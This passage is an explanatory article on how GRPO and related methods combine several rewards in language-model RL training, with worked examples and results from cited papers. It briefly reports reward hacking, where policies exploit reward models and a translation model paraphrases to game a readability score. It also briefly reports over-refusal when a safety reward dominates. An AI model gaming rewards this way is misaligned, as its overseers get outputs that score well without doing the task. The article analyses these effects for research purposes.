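# Which reward dominates when reinforcement learning optimises several at once

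## How several rewards are combined in one training run

In reinforcement learning (RL), a language model produces a response, a scoring procedure gives the response a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers use RL late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate example answers. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) describe two main branches in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*. In RL from human feedback, the reward comes from people's choices between pairs of responses. In RL with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether the answer to a maths problem is right or whether code passes its tests.

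Developers usually want a response to be correct, readable, reasonably short, in the user's language and safe. So they write or train several rewards and, most often, add them together. The training algorithm then uses the total, which does not reveal which of the rewards shapes the model. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that when one reward is much easier to earn than the others, training often maximises the easy one regardless of the weights developers chose. Whether this holds in general depends on how the algorithm uses the rewards to update the model and on how we define dominance.

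### The training loop

RL researchers call the model they are training the "policy" because it defines a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt. The usual algorithm for runs with several rewards is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

Each step starts from a batch of prompts. For every prompt the policy generates several responses, which together form a rollout group. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. The run behind DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) documents, used 16 responses for each of 32 questions, or 512 responses per step. Every reward then scores every response. With $n$ rewards and a weight $w_k$ on each, response $i$ gets the summed reward

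$$R_i = w_1 r_{1,i} + w_2 r_{2,i} + \dots + w_n r_{n,i}$$

Papers call this step scalarisation. Many runs leave all the weights at 1. GRPO next compares the $G$ responses in the group with one another:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

The result $A_i$ is the advantage: how far response $i$ scored above or below its group, in units of the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the response more probable at the next step and a negative one makes it less probable. Leaving out some safeguards, the update moves the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

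$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$$

where $\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$ is the probability that the policy assigns to response $o_i$ given prompt $q$, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ points towards the parameter change that raises that probability fastest. The advantage sets the size and sign of the push. In the basic version every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response gets the same advantage, so the decisive step of a proof and the rambling paragraph after it rise or fall together. Two safeguards keep the policy from lurching. Clipping limits what the algorithm can gain from changing a response's probability a great deal in one update, and a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far two distributions lie apart, holds the policy near a reference model.

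The update depends on the separate rewards only through the advantage $A_i$. Since GRPO subtracts the group mean, only differences between responses in the group affect $A_i$. A reward that gives all 16 responses the same score adds a constant to every total, and the subtraction removes it.

### A group of four responses

Suppose the prompt is a maths problem and the group has four responses. The correctness reward is 1 for a right answer, and the length reward is 1 for staying within 500 tokens. The table shows the advantages when the two rewards have equal weight and when correctness has double weight.

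| Response | Correctness | Length | Sum | Advantage | Sum, correctness doubled | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right, long | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | +0.45 |
| B: right, short | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.41 | 3 | +1.34 |
| C: wrong, short | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.45 |
| D: wrong, long | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −1.34 |

With equal weights, the mean reward is 1 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$. Training reinforces B and suppresses D, as intended. A, the long right answer, and C, the short wrong one, both get an advantage of zero, so this group gives the model no signal to prefer one over the other. Doubling the weight on correctness breaks the tie in A's favour.

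Because the sum is linear, each advantage splits into one part per reward. Writing $c_i$ for the correctness score and $l_i$ for the length score, with bars for group means,

$$A_i = \frac{w_c (c_i - \bar{c})}{\text{std}(R)} + \frac{w_l (l_i - \bar{l})}{\text{std}(R)}$$

At equal weights, each reward contributes ±0.71 to every response, and the two contributions cancel for response A. If the weight on correctness is doubled, correctness contributes ±0.89 and length ±0.45, so correctness has twice as much influence in this group.

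Implementations differ in the denominator. Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$ inside the root and would give B an advantage of 1.22 at equal weights. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a later DeepSeek model, uses $R_i - \text{mean}(R)$ without dividing. Neither choice changes the balance between correctness and length within a group, because each scales every advantage in the group by the same factor. Per-reward normalisation, which rescales each reward to equal spread before adding them, can change that balance.

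### What supplies the scores

Verifiable rewards come from a fixed rule or test. A program compares the final answer with the known correct one, runs code against test cases, counts tokens, or checks that the reasoning is between the right tags.

Qualities such as helpfulness have no such test, so developers train a reward model, a second model that reads a response and outputs a score. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) describes the standard method, which is to collect pairs of responses in which a judge preferred one, then train the reward model to widen the gap between the preferred response's score and the other's. Human judges are expensive, so many developers use another language model as the judge. Reward models are also prone to reward hacking, in which the policy learns to produce responses that score well without being good. *DeepSeek-R1* gives this as a reason for using only rule-based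 rewards on reasoning tasks.

A newer option is to hand a judging model a rubric, a list of criteria for the prompt at hand. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write researched, cited answers, each rubric item carries a weight and the judging model gives the response 0, 0.5 or 1 on it. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) writes the resulting reward as

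$$r(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

where $s(c_k, x, y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$ on criterion $c_k$. This is already a summed reward before anybody adds a length penalty to it. An easy criterion can compete with a hard one inside the rubric, just as a format reward can compete with correctness outside it.

Rewards from different sources rarely share a natural scale, so somebody has to decide, for example, how many tokens a correct fact is worth. *ConRub-Med* (2026), a paper on medical question answering, combines a reward for meeting criteria with a length penalty. In one of its scoring schemes, each criterion earns +1 if the response gets it right, 0 if the response omits it and −1 if the response gets it wrong, and the reward is the average over criteria. The length penalty starts at 6,144 tokens and grows linearly to −1 at 8,192, so a response of 7,168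 tokens loses 0.5. At 8,192 tokens, the penalty is as large as the difference in reward between a response that satisfies every criterion and one that addresses none.

### What real runs combined

*CLR-voyance* (2026), which trains models for clinical decisions about hospital inpatients, uses the simplest kind of combination. For two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, it adds a rubric reward, a format reward and a reward for correct tags, all at weight 1. The rubric reward cannot exceed 1. In the variant with explicit answer tags, the format reward is 1 for the right structure, so correct markup adds as much to the total as a clinically perfect answer. This need not be a problem, because the format reward cancels out of the advantages once every response in a group has the right markup.

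DeepSeek's R1 used more rewards and added them in stages. An earlier model, R1-Zero, trained on accuracy plus format at equal weight. It reasoned well but mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning text, so for R1 DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the target language. For the final RL stage, *DeepSeek-R1* gives the total as

$$\text{Reward} = \text{Reward}_{\text{reasoning}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{general}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{language}}$$

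The formula describes the rewards across a batch, and no single response receives all of them. A response to a maths problem receives accuracy, format and language rewards, while a response to a general request receives format and language rewards plus a score from one of two reward models. DeepSeek trained one model for helpfulness on 66,000 preference pairs and the other for safety on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. It assigned each general prompt to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, so no response was scored for both. The two objectives competed only indirectly, because updates from both sets of prompts changed the same parameters.

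DeepSeek also used timing as a control, adding the general prompts and preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. It had found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* merges reasoning, agent tasks and alignment with human preferences into one RL stage. Reasoning and agent tasks get a rule-based outcome reward, a length penalty and a language-consistency reward, while a judging model scores general tasks using a rubric for each prompt. *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that converts documents into structured text, describes an explicit router that sends each response to the reward for its task. Rewards can therefore be combined within one response's total, where the advantage formula above determines their relative influence, or applied to different prompts, where each group has its own advantages and one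 reward can outweigh another through updates to the model's shared parameters.

DeepSeek abandoned the mixed stage in its next generation of models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialists, each with rewards for its own domain, and then training a single model to match the output distributions of more than ten of these teachers on responses the single model generates. DeepSeek says this avoids the loss of performance common in mixed RL. Weights remain, since the new objective is a weighted sum of divergences from the teachers. Summed rewards may also remain, since different reasoning modes still train under different length penalties.

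### Three senses of "dominates"

People may mean any of three things when they say one reward dominates a run, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

A reward has the dominant influence on an update when its differences make up the largest part of the advantages, as correctness does in the right-hand columns of the table. Anyone with the scores from a training step can calculate which reward dominates, and the answer can change from one step to the next.

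A reward dominates in outcome when it ends high in the finished model while others fall. In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO on a plain sum of rewards. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the share of responses in the required format rose from 48.0% to 88.0% while accuracy fell from 33.9% to 29.9%. On the easier ScienceQA, with the same model and method, format rose from 44.7% to 99.8% and accuracy also rose, from 81.8% to 83.6%. Only the GPQA result fits the definition of dominance in outcome, and a four-point drop in accuracy on one benchmark is modest evidence.

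One reward dominates in conflict if the model follows it when two rewards favour different actions. For example, when a request sounds dangerous but is harmless, the helpfulness reward favours answering and the safety reward may favour declining. If the model declines, which researchers call over-refusal, the safety reward has dominated. Average scores can hide this, since a model may refuse in nearly every such conflict and still score well on both helpfulness and safety across thousands of prompts if conflicts are rare in the test set.

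If two rewards mostly favour the same responses, training that raises the more influential one also raises the other. The more influential reward can harm the other only if they disagree about some of the responses the policy actually produces.

### The Pareto front

When rewards conflict, even a better training method might not improve them all. Liang and colleagues start from the observation that, in general, no single policy maximises every reward at once. The best compromises form the Pareto front, the set of policies for which any change that raises one reward lowers another.

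In a hypothetical example with three policies for maths problems, policy P answers 80% correctly and keeps 40% of its responses within the length limit. Policy Q achieves 70% on both measures, and policy R 60% on both. If no achievable policy beats P or Q on one measure without losing on the other, P and Q lie on the Pareto front. Moving from P to Q lowers accuracy by ten points and raises the share of responses within the limit by thirty, so the choice between them depends on what the developer values. R lies behind the front because Q is better on both measures.

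If all the weights are positive, a policy that maximises the expected sum must lie on the front, because any policy with more of one reward and no less of the others would have a higher sum. The weights decide where on the front it lies. Summing the rewards therefore does not by itself put R behind the front. Leaving aside the KL penalty, which is meant to limit how far the policy moves, a run that ends behind the front has failed to maximise its own objective.

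Training on summed rewards can leave a model with lower scores than it could have reached. On ScienceQA, Liang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a small reasoning model, with GRPO on summed rewards and got 74.1% correct format and 67.9% accuracy. Their own method, PRISM, did better on both, with 95.3% and 69.9%. However, PRISM trains a separate variant of the model for each reward and blends their predictions at every token, which takes more computation and arguably widens the range of achievable policies. Per-reward normalisation, which needs no blending, raised correct format to 80.4% and left accuracy unchanged. The ScienceQA comparison was inconclusive for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with slightly better format from summed GRPO and slightly better accuracy from PRISM.

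*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the language-consistency reward slightly lowered the model's performance, which DeepSeek accepted in exchange for readable reasoning. This may well be a true trade-off, but a better way of combining the same rewards might also have avoided the loss. A single policy that performed better with equally readable reasoning would prove that the loss was avoidable, but no number of failed attempts to find one would prove that the original policy lies on the Pareto front.

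## When raising the total lowers one of its parts

A training step can raise the sum of the rewards while lowering one of them. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) gives a rule for when this happens. For a small update, a reward rises if the responses that score well on it tend to have high totals, and falls if they tend to have low totals. The rule depends on the responses the policy currently produces, so two rewards may conflict now even if a better policy could satisfy both.

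### The covariance law

The rule uses covariance, the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. Write $p(y)$ for the probability that the policy gives to response $y$, $s(y)$ for that response's summed reward and $r_m(y)$ for one of the separate rewards. For a single prompt, the covariance law is

$$\Delta\, \mathbb{E}[r_m] = \eta \, \text{Cov}_{y \sim p}\big(r_m(y), s(y)\big) + O(\eta^2)$$

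The left side is the change in the average of $r_m$ after one update of size $\eta$. The last term is an error that shrinks with the square of $\eta$, so for small updates the sign of the covariance determines whether the average rises or falls. With many prompts, the formula uses the covariance averaged over them.

Lu and Jiang derive the law from an idealised update that ignores the model's parameters and picks the best new distribution $q$ directly. It maximises

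$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[s(y)] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The first term favours high totals and the second keeps $q$ close to the current policy, more tightly when $\eta$ is small. The solution multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\eta s(y)}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Since $e^{\eta s}$ is close to $1 + \eta s$ for small $\eta$, the new probabilities are approximately

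$$p^{+}(y) \approx p(y)\,\big[1 + \eta\,(s(y) - \bar{s})\big]$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the mean total. Responses above the mean gain probability and responses below it lose some. Multiplying both sides by $r_m(y)$, summing over all responses and subtracting the old average leaves $\eta\,(\mathbb{E}[r_m s] - \mathbb{E}[r_m]\,\mathbb{E}[s])$, which is $\eta$ times the covariance.

The same result has been known in evolutionary biology since 1970 as part of the Price equation, in which a trait's average changes according to the trait's covariance with reproductive success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) checks an exact version in a simulation small enough to enumerate every possible response. At each step, the change in a trait's average equals the trait's covariance with the factor by which each response's probability grew or shrank. A trait can change this way even if nobody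 rewards it. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) applies the approximate law to features such as length, which may grow under a reward for formatting simply because longer responses contain more formatting.

### Two responses, then four

Lu and Jiang illustrate the law with a policy that has only two possible responses to a prompt. One is good and the other bad according to reward $m$, but the bad one has the higher total reward. If $p_t$ is the probability of the bad response at step $t$, each update multiplies its odds, $p_t/(1-p_t)$, by the same factor $e^{\eta d}$, where $d$ is the bad response's total reward minus the good one's.

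Suppose the bad response has a total of 2, the good response has a total of 1, the policy starts at 50% and $\eta$ is 0.1. After 30 steps the odds favour the bad response by about 20 to 1, so the policy gives it 95% of the time. The covariance between the total and reward $m$ is $-d\,g\,p_t(1-p_t)$, where $d$ is the bad response's lead on the total and $g$ is the good response's lead on reward $m$. As the bad response becomes more likely, the covariance moves towards zero but stays negative, so the average of reward $m$ falls more slowly but never rises.

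With more rewards and more kinds of response, the sign depends on what else is in the sum. For a weighted sum with weights $w_j$,

$$\text{Cov}(r_m, s) = \sum_j w_j \,\text{Cov}(r_m, r_j)$$

and one term of this sum is the reward's covariance with itself, its variance, which is never negative. A reward with a positive weight therefore always pushes itself upwards, and it falls only if the other rewards outweigh that push.

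A hypothetical model answers 30% of its maths problems correctly and keeps half its responses short. Only 1.25% of its responses are both correct and short, so nearly all its short answers are wrong. Accuracy has a variance of $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$, and its covariance with brevity is $0.0125 - 0.3 \times 0.5 = -0.1375$. With equal weights, accuracy's covariance with the total reward is $0.21 - 0.1375 = +0.0725$, so accuracy rises.

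Now we add a format reward that has the same covariance with accuracy. To keep the example simple, we assume the short responses are exactly the ones in the right format, perhaps because the model omits the closing tag after long working. Accuracy's covariance with the total becomes $0.21 - 0.1375 - 0.1375 = -0.065$, so accuracy falls even though its reward and weight are unchanged.

| Response | Share | Accuracy + brevity (mean 0.8) | Probability | Accuracy + brevity + format (mean 1.3) | Probability |
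|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 1.25% | 2 | rises | 3 | rises |
| Right, long | 28.75% | 1 | rises | 1 | falls |
| Wrong, short | 48.75% | 1 | rises | 2 | rises |
| Wrong, long | 21.25% | 0 | falls | 0 | falls |

The long correct answers cause the reversal. Their total reward is 1 with or without the format reward, but adding the format reward raises the mean from 0.8 to 1.3, which puts them below average. With $\eta = 0.1$, one update takes accuracy from 30% to about 30.7% without the format reward and to about 29.3% with it. Giving accuracy a larger weight $w$ makes the update raise accuracy again once $0.21w$ exceeds 0.275, or $w$ exceeds about 1.31.

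The covariance's sign can also change during training while the weights stay fixed, because the covariance depends on the policy, which keeps changing. If the idealised update is repeated with all three rewards weighted equally, accuracy falls to about 19% by step 15. It then recovers, passing 30% again by step 28, because correct, short, well-formatted responses have the highest total reward and eventually become common. A real run might never recover, because at the start fewer than one in five groups of 16 responses would contain such a response, and training cannot reinforce a response that the policy does not produce.

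The law does not directly favour the reward that is easiest to earn. If the same model answered 70% of problems correctly, accuracy would be the easiest of the three rewards to earn, but its variance would still be 0.21, and with the same two covariances it would still fall. Ease matters only indirectly, through a reward's spread and how early in training the policy learns to earn it.

### Which models lost accuracy

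Lu and Jiang looked for such losses on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems, keeping a fifth for testing. They trained three small open models from Alibaba's Qwen family: Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, its instruction-tuned version, and the newer Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Each response was scored 0 or 1 on three rewards. Accuracy required the right final answer. Clarity required a marked final answer and some visible step-by-step structure, such as two bullet points or two words like "first" and "then". Conciseness required a response shorter than the running average of all training responses, so the limit tightened as responses shrank.

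Lu and Jiang compared nine existing ways of combining rewards. Five work on the rewards themselves, including fixed equal weights and a Lagrangian method that raises the weight of a reward that misses its target. The other four compute a gradient for each reward and then combine the gradients. They counted a run as showing interference if one reward fell from its peak by more than 15% of its range, and by more than the usual noise, while another kept improving.

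Including the paper's own method, 19 of the 30 runs showed interference, and accuracy was the reward that fell in all 19. Eighteen of these runs were on the two Qwen2.5 models, and the other was on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with equal weights. The runs used REINFORCE++, an RL algorithm without GRPO's clipping, but repeating them with GRPO gave much the same division between models. Among the larger models tested, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell from its peak on all except Qwen3-8B-Base.

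With three equally weighted rewards, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base's accuracy peaked at about 50% and ended at 36%, still 34 points above the untrained model. RL runs can also deteriorate with a single reward, so Lu and Jiang trained the same model on accuracy alone. It ended at 53.5%, about 6 points below its peak, compared with a 14-point drop with all three rewards, so most of the loss came from the added rewards. With only 100 test problems, differences of a few points could be noise, but the 17-point gap in final accuracy, averaged over three random seeds, is unlikely to be.

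The other tasks suggest that length was the main cause. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 56.5% to 42.4% as the programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19. On XSum, a news summarisation set, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and a score for how much of the reference summary they covered fell from 0.241 to 0.054. The faithfulness score rose because it measured how much of the summary's wording appeared in the reference, and a four-token summary contains few words that could fail to match. The experiments show clearly that a conciseness reward can damage a task that needs length, but they show much less about other combinations of rewards, because every task in the study included the conciseness reward.

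### Falling accuracy despite positive covariance

The covariance law should have given warning of these declines, but it did so only for the mildest. On IFEval, a test of following instructions such as word limits, Lu and Jiang used a capped word count as a stand-in for helpfulness. This reward covaried negatively with the total on 42% of training prompts, far more than any other reward, and ended 0.04 below its starting value. But its average covariance with the total was very slightly positive, which under the law implies a slow rise.

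The larger losses occurred even though very few training prompts had a negative covariance between the affected reward and the total. In the MATH-500 runs where accuracy fell from 50% to 36%, almost none did. On XSum, where coverage collapsed, about 2% did. The more traditional check of whether gradients for different rewards point in opposing directions also found no persistent conflict on the three small Qwen models.

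Lu and Jiang attribute these misses to the law being local, meaning that it describes one update and not where a run will end. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a series of small rises does not add up to a fall. Averages over a run could hide a late period of negative covariance, but the moving average of accuracy's covariance with the advantages was usually between 0.05 and 0.16. More likely, the real updates differed from the idealised one enough to affect the outcome.

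The idealised update can change each response's probability separately, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for every response, so learning to be brief on an easy problem can shorten the working on a hard one. Lu and Jiang extend the law to clipped algorithms such as GRPO, showing that a reward still does not fall if clipping removes less of the update than the margin by which the reward would have risen. But the covariance formula carries over only for a policy with a separate adjustable parameter for every complete response. Another difference is that the covariances came from training prompts and the accuracy figures from test problems.

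The choice of optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes, may matter too. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested a closely related law, which predicts changes in the policy's entropy (how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens) from a covariance between log-probabilities and advantages. The measured changes correlated only weakly with the predictions. The paper suggests this is because the theory assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, while the actual training used a different optimiser. If that is right, the covariance law for rewards probably has the same weakness, and a positive covariance in a real run is only weak evidence that a reward will not fall.

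### Raising the weight of a reward at risk

Lu and Jiang also turned the law into a training method. An earlier version of their paper called it covariance-targeted weight adaptation (CTWA), and the current version calls it COVER. At each step it measures the covariance between each reward and the advantages after clipping, and keeps a moving average $\bar{c}_m$ for each. If the average is below a target $c_m^*$, the method raises that reward's weight $\lambda_m$:

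$$\log \lambda_m \leftarrow \log \lambda_m + \eta_\lambda \,\max(0,\; c_m^* - \bar{c}_m)$$

With $\eta_\lambda$ at 0.05, the value in the earlier version, a shortfall of 0.3 raises the weight by about 1.5% per step. Weights never decrease, though a reward's share of the total can shrink if other weights rise faster. A target above zero lets the method raise a weight before the covariance turns negative.

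The results on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, averaged over three seeds, depend heavily on the target for accuracy:

| Target for accuracy | Final accuracy | Drop from peak |
|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 35.8% | 14.9 points |
| 0.15 | 35.1% | 16.5 points |
| 0.20 | 38.9% | 12.8 points |
| 0.30 | 38.3% | 11.7 points |
| 0.40 | 43.5% | 10.1 points |

The earlier version reported that CTWA, with a target of 0.15, gave the most balanced performance of the methods compared. In the newer experiments, CTWA with that target does no better than equal weights. With targets of 0.20 or higher, the measured covariance never reaches the target, so the method raises accuracy's weight at every step regardless of how accuracy is doing. At 0.40, accuracy ends up with 74% of the total weight. A simple schedule that raised the weight at a similar rate might work just as well.

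The gain came with a lower conciseness score, which ended at 0.859 with the 0.40 target, against 0.959 with equal weights. Lu and Jiang say that the method protects one reward by sacrificing some of another, rather than improving both. On MBPP it reduced the fall in the pass rate from 14.1 points to 9.0, but the programs were again longer. On XSum, coverage lost nearly half its value within ten steps, before the weights had moved far, and never recovered. Under GRPO the method did about as well as equal weights on all three small Qwen models, which leaves little reason to prefer it there.

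### Why the models might differ

The covariance law does not explain why the same rewards and methods cost the Qwen2.5 models accuracy and mostly spared Qwen3. For this Lu and Jiang turn to the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which concerns the whole course of training. If $V$ is the expected total and $V^*$ its highest possible value, the condition is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\nabla_\theta V\|^2 \ge \mu\,(V^* - V)$$

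for some positive constant $\mu$. In plain words, the slope must be steep wherever the policy is far from its best, so training cannot get stuck on a flat stretch halfway up. Lu and Jiang suggest that where $\mu$ is small, a model may stall at a policy that satisfies the easy rewards and neglects the hard one. Their formula is

$$\mu = \frac{1}{2B}\left(\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}\, s^*\, \gamma - 2B\sigma_{\max}\right)$$

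Here $p^*$ is the policy's current probability of producing the best response, $s^*$ is that response's total, and $B$ is a bound on all totals. The factor $\gamma$ is larger when the gradients from a response's tokens reinforce one another, and $\sigma_{\max}$ measures how strongly a change in the parameters can move the model's outputs. A model that already produces the best response fairly often should therefore train more smoothly.

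The assumptions are strong. Each prompt must have exactly one best response, although most maths problems allow many equally good write-ups. The gradients from any two tokens in a response must point in broadly the same direction. Until the policy is optimal, no token may have a probability above $1-\varepsilon$, for some fixed $\varepsilon$.

That last assumption makes the formula uninformative, because it caps the probability of a response of $L$ tokens at $(1-\varepsilon)^L$. This keeps $p^*/(1-p^*)$ below $1/(L\varepsilon)$. In Lu and Jiang's definition, $\gamma$ is at most about $\varepsilon\sqrt{L}\,\sigma_{\min}$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is no larger than $\sigma_{\max}$. The positive term in the bracket is therefore at most about $B\sigma_{\min}/\sqrt{L}$, which is always less than the $2B\sigma_{\max}$ subtracted from it. So $\mu$ is negative for every suboptimal policy, and the condition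 guarantees nothing because any model satisfies it when $\mu$ is negative.

Even a positive $\mu$ would guarantee progress only for the total, which can rise while one of its parts falls. Lu and Jiang present the analysis mainly as an explanatory framework, since calculating its token-level quantities would take too much compute for modern models. They also tried a training method based on an approximation to it, but it didn't produce the gains they had hoped for. It remains unexplained why Qwen3 mostly kept its accuracy where Qwen2.5 lost it.

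## How a reward's spread and its normalisation set its influence

Under GRPO, a reward's influence on the update depends on how much its scores vary within a rollout group. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for this dependence and argues that it makes training neglect rewards whose scores vary little. The paper proposes normalising each reward separately. This protects low-variance rewards, but it also discards information about how large the differences between responses were, and it can amplify differences that don't matter.

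### Spread under a plain sum

The formula gives the correlation between a reward and the advantage. Correlation is covariance divided by the spreads of both quantities, so it always lies between −1 and 1. For a reward $r_i$ with spread $\sigma_i$, in a group whose totals have spread $\sigma$,

$$\text{Corr}(r_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \ne i} \text{Cov}(r_i, r_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma}$$

If the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the advantage reduces to $\sigma_i/\sigma$, its own spread divided by the spread of the total. Ichihara and colleagues simulate two such rewards with spreads of 1 and 5. The spread of the total is $\sqrt{1 + 25} \approx 5.10$, so the first reward's correlation with the advantage is 0.20 and the second's is 0.98.

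Under the covariance law, a small idealised update on one prompt raises each reward's average, measured in units of that reward's spread, by the step size times this correlation. By this measure, the second reward rises five times as fast as the first, even though both have a weight of 1. A weight multiplies a reward's spread, so a developer who scores helpfulness from 0 to 10 and format from 0 to 1 may have accidentally given helpfulness ten times the weight.

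If two rewards conflict, optimising their total can lower the one with the smaller spread. Its covariance with the total is $\sigma_s^2 + \rho\,\sigma_s\sigma_l$, where $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_l$ are the smaller and larger spreads and $\rho$ is the correlation between the rewards. This covariance is negative when $\rho$ is below $-\sigma_s/\sigma_l$. The middle columns of the table assume uncorrelated rewards.

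| Ratio of spreads | Larger reward's correlation with the advantage | Smaller reward's correlation with the advantage | Smaller reward falls if $\rho$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | never |
| 2 to 1 | 0.89 | 0.45 | −0.50 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.95 | 0.32 | −0.33 |
| 5 to 1 | 0.98 | 0.20 | −0.20 |

When one reward's standard deviation is three times the other's, it accounts for 90% of the variance in the advantages, and a mild conflict between the two is enough to make the other reward fall.

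### Rescaling each reward first

Per-reward normalisation replaces the GRPO advantage with

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_{k,1}, \dots, r_{k,G})}{\text{std}(r_{k,1}, \dots, r_{k,G})}$$

Ichihara and colleagues set all the weights to 1. Each of $n$ uncorrelated rewards then has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with the advantage, or 0.71 for two rewards, whatever their original spreads. Multiplying a reward by 10 or adding a constant to it does not change the advantage. This helps when the scores come from a reward model whose scale has no obvious meaning.

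The normalisation method can change which response training favours. Ichihara and colleagues give an example with three responses and two rewards. The paper's printed GRPO advantages do not follow from its own mean and standard deviation, so the table gives recalculated values.

| Response | First reward | Second reward | GRPO advantage | Advantage with per-reward normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
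| A | 0.1 | 0.15 | −1.26 | −0.30 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.13 | +0.07 | +0.46 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.05 | +1.19 | −0.16 |

GRPO favours C, which is far ahead on the first reward. Normalising each reward separately favours B, because it treats a difference of 0.04 on the second reward as equal to one of 0.33 on the first. This may be an improvement if the two scales were arbitrary. But if the developer chose them deliberately, so that 0.1 on one is worth 0.1 on the other, then C is the best response and normalisation wrongly favours B. The relative weight of the two rewards also varies between prompts, because each group has its own spreads.

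A reward's large spread is sometimes mostly noise. Ichihara and colleagues tested this case by simulating a policy that chose among 50 actions. Three rewards ranked the actions in the same order on average, but their noise had standard deviations of roughly 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO gave most of the influence to the noisiest reward, and the policy improved slowly or not at all on the other two. With per-reward normalisation, it improved on all three.

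### Translation and reply length

Ichihara and colleagues also trained three language models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward was BLEURT, a learned score for how closely a translation matches a reference. The other was a readability formula for Japanese text, and its scores varied more within groups than BLEURT's did.

With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GRPO raised the readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered BLEURT from 0.65 to 0.60. The model had mostly stopped translating and was instead paraphrasing the source in simple English, to which the readability formula gave high scores. With per-reward normalisation, readability ended at 0.69 and BLEURT at 0.66. With Sarashina, a model built for Japanese, per-reward normalisation raised both scores, and BLEURT reached 0.69, close to the 0.70 from GRPO trained on BLEURT alone.

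Translation into Chinese showed the same failure. Before training, 14.7% of Llama's outputs were not in Chinese. That share rose to 68.7% under GRPO but fell to 5.6% with per-reward normalisation. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation did not help, as the share was 70.7%.

However, the readability reward was faulty because it gave high scores to text in the wrong language. When Ichihara and colleagues added a heavy penalty for output that a language detector did not recognise as Chinese, the non-Chinese share fell to 1.2% under GRPO and 0.6% with normalisation. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, then chose GRPO's translations over the untrained model's 71.5% of the time, and chose those produced with normalisation 74.0% of the time. So most of the damage occurred only when the reward was faulty and also had a large spread, and fixing the reward removed nearly all of it.

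The judge's preferences are also hard to interpret. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the Japanese task, normalisation left BLEURT at 0.67 and raised readability only from 0.66 to 0.67. The judge still preferred the trained model 88.8% of the time, so something improved that neither reward measured well.

Another test used AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. A reward model that tends to prefer long replies competed with a rule that gave full marks to replies within 10% of a reference answer's length.

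| Method (Qwen) | Reward model score | Length score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.55 | 0.42 |
| GRPO | 5.81 | 0.36 |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 6.24 | 0.34 |
| Per-reward normalisation | 5.51 | 0.44 |

The reward model dominated the length reward under GRPO, even though length is far easier to measure than the quality of a reply. Llama showed the same pattern. This is evidence against the idea that the most measurable reward always comes to dominate training.

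Normalisation protected the length score but eliminated the gain on the reward model. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome for two conflicting rewards, but it leaves both scores roughly where they were before training. The formula predicts this lack of progress, since two normalised rewards with correlation $\rho$ each have a correlation of $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ with the advantage, which is only 0.32 at $\rho = -0.8$. The advantages also shrink because the two rewards largely cancel.

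### Differences that the total hides

Liu and colleagues arrived at per-reward normalisation through a different problem. GRPO can give the same advantages to groups with quite different scores. Their simplest case has two responses and two rewards, each 0 or 1. The table gives the better response's advantage, and the other response's advantage is the negative of that number.

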